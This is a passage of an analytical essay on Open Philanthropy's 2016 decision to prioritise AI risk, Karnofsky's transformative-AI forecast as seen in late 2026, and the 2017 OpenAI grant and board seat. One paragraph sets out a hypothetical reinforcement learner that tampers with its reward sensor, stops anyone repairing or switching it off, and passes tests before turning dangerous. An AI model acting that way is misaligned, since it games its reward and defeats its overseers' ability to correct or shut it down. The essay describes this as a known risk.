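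Karnofsky relied most on an exercise with three technical advisers, the machine learning researchers Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah. Over several months, they listed the "core open problems" of AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not managed to reproduce, and discussed how someone might solve each one. Three more early-career researchers joined them for a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices and then helped refine the list.

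The list of problems did not seem especially long, though it could easily have been incomplete. Many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. One of them, unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data, might turn out to be very hard. Together, the participants' estimates pointed to a probability of 10 per cent or more that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

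Readers had to take most of this on trust, because Karnofsky did not share the list or the individual estimates. He disclosed that Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample. He defended relying on them by saying that he had access to no other such discussions, and that few of the other AI researchers to whom he described his conclusions seemed to find them clearly unreasonable.

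Karnofsky was right not to discard evidence just because it came from friends. But people willing to spend months listing the obstacles to powerful AI probably already think that someone might overcome them, so the 10 per cent estimate partly reflects who took part. The six participants had also discussed the question together for months, so their estimates weren't independent.

Karnofsky also considered the field's history of false alarms. He found one period, before the mid-1970s, when researchers had been much too optimistic, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them. He thought researchers had been fairly cautious since then. He answered the objection that such an extreme event needed extraordinary evidence by arguing that two comparable changes had happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300.

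### Why he did not think this was Pascal's Mugging

In 2012 Karnofsky rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a gift to SI. He still thought that being unable to prove a probability very low was no reason to call it reasonably high. But his new figure came from an investigation that could have led him to a lower one. He would have lowered it if the advisers had found a longer and more varied list of problems or given lower odds. Much later dates in the surveys would also have changed his thinking.

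He also thought that he could tell a 10 per cent chance from a smaller one. For example, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5 per cent or less, and gave the same odds to a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer. He could name several difficult steps in the life sciences, some with long delays for experiments and regulators, and could find no equivalent in AI. Without investigation, those two advances might have looked about as likely as transformative AI.

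This is a good answer about transformative AI itself. But a grant does good only if transformative AI arrives, would otherwise have gone badly, and goes better because of the grant. If, purely for illustration, the chances of these were 10 per cent, 5 per cent and 1 per cent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 20,000. That is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's Mugging, but Karnofsky had investigated only the first of the three in this way, and he gave no numbers for the others.

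### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, through advances such as better medical diagnosis, safer roads and faster science. He worried about two kinds of catastrophe. Misuse risk is the danger that terrorists, authoritarians or others seeking power will use AI, or technologies that AI helps to develop, for bad ends. Accident risk is the danger that AI systems will do great harm that nobody intended. He gave less priority to unemployment and inequality, because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

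His argument about accidents began with systems that pursue goals. As these systems become more capable, they will find more effective and less predictable ways to reach their goals. Programmers may write down a different goal from the one they have in mind, or a system may fail to detect that its circumstances have changed. People may then mistake harmful behaviour for clever behaviour, or the harmful behaviour may appear only in complicated situations that their tests did not include. Companies or governments racing each other may skip precautions.

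Open Philanthropy's example was a program that learns by reinforcement. DeepMind's Atari player received the game score as its reward, so it learned to play well. A more capable program with access to the wider world might find that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward to always show the maximum. It would then do best by stopping anyone from repairing the sensor or switching it off. This is formally a correct solution to the problem the programmers set. A program would probably need to be sophisticated and know a lot about the world to discover this solution, so it could pass every test and become dangerous only in use.

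Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. Researchers disagreed widely about this, and he thought he might change his mind within a year or two. His case for importance therefore relied on the size of the stakes. He thought they were so much greater than in any of Open Philanthropy's work on American policy that they more than made up for a 10 per cent chance of mattering within 20 years. He had also looked at other upheavals, such as very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing, and thought that few apart from pandemics were much more likely in that time.

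Karnofsky argued that philanthropists should treat a twenty-year timeline as urgent because new fields grow slowly. If the chance of transformative AI in that time had been negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but as a lower priority.

### Neglectedness

Few of the many people working on AI worked on its risks. Most organisations that did were tied to effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Academic researchers had little career incentive to take up the subject. Elon Musk was now putting time and significant funding into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

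Karnofsky admitted that the rich AI laboratories might eventually do all the necessary work themselves, which would make Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary. A year later, Dewey (2017) reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on Open Philanthropy's progress, that few other funders had entered the field.

### Tractability

Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early. The forecast weakened his old argument that early research would be out of date by the time it was needed, since the methods of 2016 were more likely to matter if transformative AI came within 20 years. He had also learned of more problems that researchers could already study, such as how to design programs with no incentive to tamper with their rewards. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others.

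Such work might solve part of the eventual problem, or at least show what a solution would need. Karnofsky argued that even if it did neither, it could still train people who would be useful later. That argument is hard to test, because almost any research programme trains people. Dewey acknowledged in 2017 that it was very hard to get feedback on whether the work was helping, and planned to measure the field's growth instead. Growth can show whether grants attract researchers, but not whether those researchers make AI safer.

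The worry that research from this period would be irrelevant was wrong in at least one important case. Dewey praised a joint project by OpenAI and DeepMind, which Open Philanthropy had not directly funded, in which a program learned from people's ratings of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to train ChatGPT. The method also made AI products more useful, and so probably sped up the industry.

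The danger in policy work was that it could encourage regulation, which Karnofsky thought in 2016 would probably be unhelpful because it might delay useful systems or drive research abroad. People whom Open Philanthropy paid to study misuse would have a reason to seek attention, and alarming news coverage could lead to bad laws. Karnofsky answered that the risks had already received enough publicity to make premature regulation possible. He wanted to fund careful public analysis of whether governments should act, even if it concluded that they should wait.

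Karnofsky's main safeguard against doing harm was to know leading AI researchers and the people who had thought longest about the risks. But he feared that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views. Open Philanthropy therefore needed to hear from outsiders, since closer contact with the same people could not fix that problem.

### What other researchers thought

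Over about two months, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI and machine learning researchers whom its staff did not know well, and held 25 conversations. It made a particular effort to find sceptics. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most researchers had not thought much about the risks, but those who had views generally seemed to support the plan. Karnofsky became slightly more optimistic about the cause.

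These conversations are reasonable evidence that many researchers would not object to the work, which mattered to a funder hoping to recruit them, but they are poor evidence of what the field believed. Ten of the 35 conversations had not taken place, and a few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk. Those who did talk may have been polite because Open Philanthropy might fund them.

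### A bet of staff time

Karnofsky called the new priority a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was placing on any other cause that year, but he meant senior staff time more than money. He saw few grants that were ready to make and wasn't sure he would find large ones. Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could spend well, so he would normally have preferred a cause that took less work. He expected to review the decision after about a year.

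In April he had explained the reasoning behind such bets, which Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who cares only about expected value can therefore back projects that are more than 90 per cent likely to fail, if a few successes are large enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's early support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution. Coefficient Giving still expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

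Karnofsky accepted that a funder who works this way will often look overconfident and badly informed, and will sometimes be so. He would not exclude friends as advisers, because he thought he might then miss the best ideas. Staff were to disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. These precautions are sensible, but hits-based giving also makes mistakes hard to detect, because the funder expects most grants to fail.

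### The forecast in late 2026

Karnofsky's 20-year period ends in May 2036. By December 2026, AI had come much closer to meeting his science test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own work. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it relied on most.

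*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

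AI does not yet pass the science test, because a scientist has to decide which problems are worth studying as well as solve them. The test also concerns some technology other than AI, while most of METR's evidence is about AI research. Even if a system did pass, people might not recognise it for years, because they can credit a technology with a revolution only after the revolution has happened.

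AI does not pass the jobs test either. A large share of the world's jobs in 2016 consisted of physical work such as farming, building and cleaning, and robots cannot yet do most of that work cheaply. The United States unemployment rate, about 4 per cent in November 2026, is weaker evidence, because the test is about what AI could do at a competitive price and employers can be slow to adopt it.

The wage-based version of the test is easier to pass, since office workers in rich countries earn a disproportionate share of total wages. But even in office work, AI is less reliable than its benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

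On the AI technology test, no change on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened yet. AI that improves AI may be more likely to cause one than the surveillance and weapons Karnofsky mentioned. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power might hold it back.

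Transformative AI has not arrived, but that does little to show whether 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate in 2016. If it arrives by 2036, a forecaster who said 10 per cent will have given the outcome ten times the probability that a forecaster who said 1 per cent did. If it does not, the forecaster who said 1 per cent will have done better by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Its absence in 2036 would therefore barely count against Karnofsky, but its arrival by then would count heavily against people who had dismissed the possibility.

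The reasoning behind the figure is easier to judge, and it has held up well. A few general methods produced progress across many kinds of intellectual work, as he had thought possible. Unsupervised learning, which might have stopped the field, instead became the basis of language models, which learn mainly by predicting unlabelled text. His estimate looks reasonable for 2016 and, if anything, cautious.

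Karnofsky's *Where AI forecasting stands today* (2021) repeated the figure of more than 10 per cent by 2036 and added about 50 per cent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. In late 2025 he put the chance above 50 per cent by about 2031. He was replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), which argued that Open Philanthropy had expected powerful AI much too late and had drowned out people with better judgement. Yudkowsky compared conceding a 10 per cent chance by 2036 to standing up on a sinking ship to announce a 10 per cent chance that it would sink within a week.

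Karnofsky answered that a chance of 10 to 50 per cent had been plenty to justify urgent action, and that he had spent a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only three, five or ten years. He argued that a funder can make good decisions with a mediocre forecast if those decisions would also be good under other forecasts. The 2016 post supports him, since he wrote there that the cause would have had a lower priority without the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Yudkowsky's criticism applies more strongly to later estimates, such as the median date of about 2050 that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave in 2020.

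## The 2017 OpenAI grant and board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, was then a nonprofit with about 40 staff. Karnofsky joined its board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety.

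OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this partnership. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI labs, groups working on AI risk, and their own technical advisers.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on the grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI, though staff thought the money would probably do some good too. They wanted a close relationship with an organisation outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the research, and employed some of the best people. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description, and that Vicarious, a more secretive company, might.

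The staff argued that labs like these would determine whether a talented researcher could make a career in AI safety, and would shape the policy debate if transformative AI seemed close. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

The argument drew on the 2016 forecast. The staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They also doubted that anyone could plan well more than ten years ahead, so they preferred a position that let them respond to many possible situations over a bet on one line of research.

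This was a reasonable argument for a long partnership, but Open Philanthropy had agreed to only three years of funding. A seat on a leading lab's board is most valuable when the lab's AI is becoming powerful. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI about openness. At its launch, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI broadly as a protection against its dangers. Open Philanthropy's staff thought this might be right, but might also be the opposite of what was needed if safety came to depend on keeping some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the second view, and the staff knew of no remaining clear disagreement. They expected new disagreements, and thought that two organisations with similar values and different assumptions could learn from arguing.

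The staff also disclosed several personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties matter because the staff relied largely on their technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs. The advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance. But the staff also judged that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy, which was harder for friends and employees to judge impartially. Consulting other organisations was a sensible check, though the grant page gives none of their opinions.

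### How large the grant was

In early 2018 Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin that Open Philanthropy was giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*). OpenAI's $10 million a year was therefore 5 to 10 per cent of Open Philanthropy's giving. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had granted $5.5 million to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley for research on AI that serves human values, less than a fifth of the total OpenAI was to receive.

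MIRI got $500,000 in 2016, one-sixtieth of the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes three reservations that limited the grant. Staff were not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than other research on AI safety, and they had trouble judging the technical quality of its work. Because they had made few other grants in the field, they also feared that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended.

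In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The staff had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic. Most of their advisers' opinions still left them sceptical of MIRI's research, but they were now more confident that it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made more AI grants by then, so they worried less about what a large grant to MIRI would signal.

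The new grant gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, one-eighth of OpenAI's $10 million. Much of the gap reflects the different sizes of the two organisations. Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget, so $10 million a year would have been around four times MIRI's whole budget. But the gap also reflects a choice by Open Philanthropy's staff, who thought that influence inside a lab building powerful AI was worth more than a much larger programme of grants to people who worked only on AI's dangers.

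### Had OpenAI sold its seat for money or for a good name?

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, because its $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else in return, most obviously endorsement by a funder known for caring about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

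In the comments, Hoffman said he was less worried about this misleading people who already followed the subject than about it misleading someone deciding a year later where to put resources. He expected that person to see that Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and the safety groups, and that none of them had clearly criticised OpenAI, and to conclude that they all approved of it.

Some readers objected that OpenAI had famous founders and no trouble hiring, so it had little need for Open Philanthropy's reputation. Another pointed out that OpenAI might not have received all of the billion dollars it had been pledged, so $30 million might matter a great deal. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because the grant would then substantially expand an organisation he thought was making AI more dangerous.

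The reader was right about the money. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from all its other donors. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 22 per cent of the total and not far short of Musk's contribution. Hoffman had wrongly assumed the grant was small, and inferred from this that OpenAI wanted an endorsement. OpenAI may have valued the endorsement anyway, but Hoffman's reply to the reader is now the more important objection.

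### Did the grant speed up a race?

Critics of the grant pressed this objection harder after ChatGPT came out and other companies hurried to compete with it. They argued that Open Philanthropy had helped fund the race it feared, and that speeding up AI development even slightly could outweigh whatever Karnofsky had achieved on the board.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad if nothing else changes, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said the grant was largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, not just boosting it. A transcript of the interview is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, but he seems to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's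 better ones.

Another defender, who had reread the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky, argued that OpenAI had not needed the money. Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join and would not have minded a refusal. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. On this view, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down.

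A commenter replied that some critics did imagine that OpenAI would not have existed without the grant, but that often they were comparing it with an OpenAI that had less money, or had to accept less favourable terms from someone else. Another commenter likened AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. If a lab can already pay for m draws, the chance that the next 30 turn failure into success is

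0.99^m × (1 − 0.99^30).

If other donors gave $105 million, about what OpenAI's figures imply, the grant would add 9 percentage points to the chance of at least one breakthrough. If they gave the $1 billion that the backers had pledged, it would add about a thousandth of a percentage point. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and real experiments are not independent of one another, but the example shows that the dispute depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere.

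The evidence suggests that OpenAI could have replaced most of the grant, with some trouble. Musk stopped funding OpenAI during talks in late 2017, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. OpenAI was therefore short of cash at a time when $10 million mattered, but it found another donor quickly. In September 2017 Altman reportedly saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that donors were interested and investors far more so. The money itself probably did little to speed up AI, and without it OpenAI would most likely have turned to investors earlier.

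The people working at OpenAI may have mattered more than the grant money. One supporter of the grant guessed that employees with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years. The supporter thought most of them would have worked there without the grant, and that their presence was probably good on balance. But if the guess is roughly right, even a small share of that effect would be larger than anything $30 million could buy. That makes Ben Hoffman's worry about endorsement more serious than his argument about the price, although nobody has shown how many people joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy seemed to approve of it.

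Safety work could also speed up the AI industry, as training models on people's ratings probably did. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, traces OpenAI's work on code generation to AI safety projects. Karnofsky had joined the board partly to encourage safety research, so if he succeeded, he may have sped up OpenAI's progress as well as making the company safer.

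### On the board

Karnofsky's formal power at OpenAI was greatest in early 2018, when he was one of only four directors. When Musk left that February, OpenAI (2018) listed the other three as Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Altman, all founders of OpenAI. By the end of 2020 the board had grown to eight members.

The best evidence of what Karnofsky did at OpenAI comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused the organization's leaders of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. The case made the founders' emails public. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury found for OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

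In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over whether to turn it into a company and who would control it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a summary of a conversation with Altman that Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser close to Musk, sent to Musk that month. Altman had told her that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

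Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* interprets the email as showing that Open Philanthropy was unhappy with the plan. That is probably right, but Musk heard Karnofsky's view at third hand. Altman was also assuring Musk at the time that he was happy to keep the nonprofit, so Altman had a reason to make donations look plentiful.

The founders did drop the plan that month, but their quarrel with Musk over control is enough to explain it. OpenAI wrote in its own history that it needed billions of dollars for computing. In March 2019 it announced a company whose investors could earn a limited return. Karnofsky was still a director, and how he voted is not public. If he had tried to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, he at most delayed the change.

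The seat at least kept Open Philanthropy informed. In an email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had meant to fund "a closed, for profit thing". Open Philanthropy had Karnofsky on the board, and if Zilis's account is correct, he had objected early.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021 because of a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had founded Anthropic, a competitor, with Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff. There was no public announcement of his departure at the time. Loeber (2023), in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed the date from archived web pages and tax filings.

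Karnofsky had to leave OpenAI's board, but the problem began with the original arrangement, which made Open Philanthropy's influence depend on one person. His closest ties at OpenAI were to employees who might leave, and when they left and started a rival, Open Philanthropy lost its director too.

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her to take over his seat. A reader answered that the three-year agreement had already expired, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but could not have appointed her.

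In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner resigned. Toner (2023) wrote that the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company effectively, not to slow its work. At the 2026 trial she testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She said she was used to the board not being told things.

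Her testimony concerns the years after Karnofsky left, and he may have been better informed when OpenAI was small and he visited regularly. But it weakens the argument that Open Philanthropy should have fought harder to keep a seat. So does the fact that four directors removed the chief executive in 2023 but could not make the removal last.

### Open Philanthropy's own questions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply after three years, when it would consider renewal. It does not appear to have published any of these reviews. The grant page lists three questions for them, which outsiders can now try to answer.

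Staff wanted to know whether OpenAI would still be one of the few leading AI research groups, and it clearly is. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". By the time he lost his lawsuit, the company was worth $852 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on its nonprofit parent's wealth. The best thing to be said for Open Philanthropy's judgement is that it picked out OpenAI when OpenAI had about 40 staff.

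They also asked how well Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders would agree about the risks. The optimism of 2017 on this point did not last. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei and his co-founders left partly because they took the possibility of catastrophe more seriously than Altman did and no longer trusted him. Christiano, the other adviser named in the disclosures, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 to help oversee safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Like Karnofsky in 2017, he hoped to do more good from inside OpenAI.

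Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment in April 2024 (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*) and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. This makes his statements about OpenAI hard to weigh. When he defended OpenAI in 2023, his wife was already helping to run its rival Anthropic, which gave him some reason to be harsher than he was, but he was also defending his own grant.

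The hardest question is whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought. The defender who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky said he made room for safety and governance on the board and urged the other leaders to spend time on them. According to a secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher believed the seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of confidentiality agreements. Both accounts are plausible, and boards do a lot of useful work in private. But neither account includes a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky, and the one specific intervention in the court records concerned a change OpenAI made anyway.
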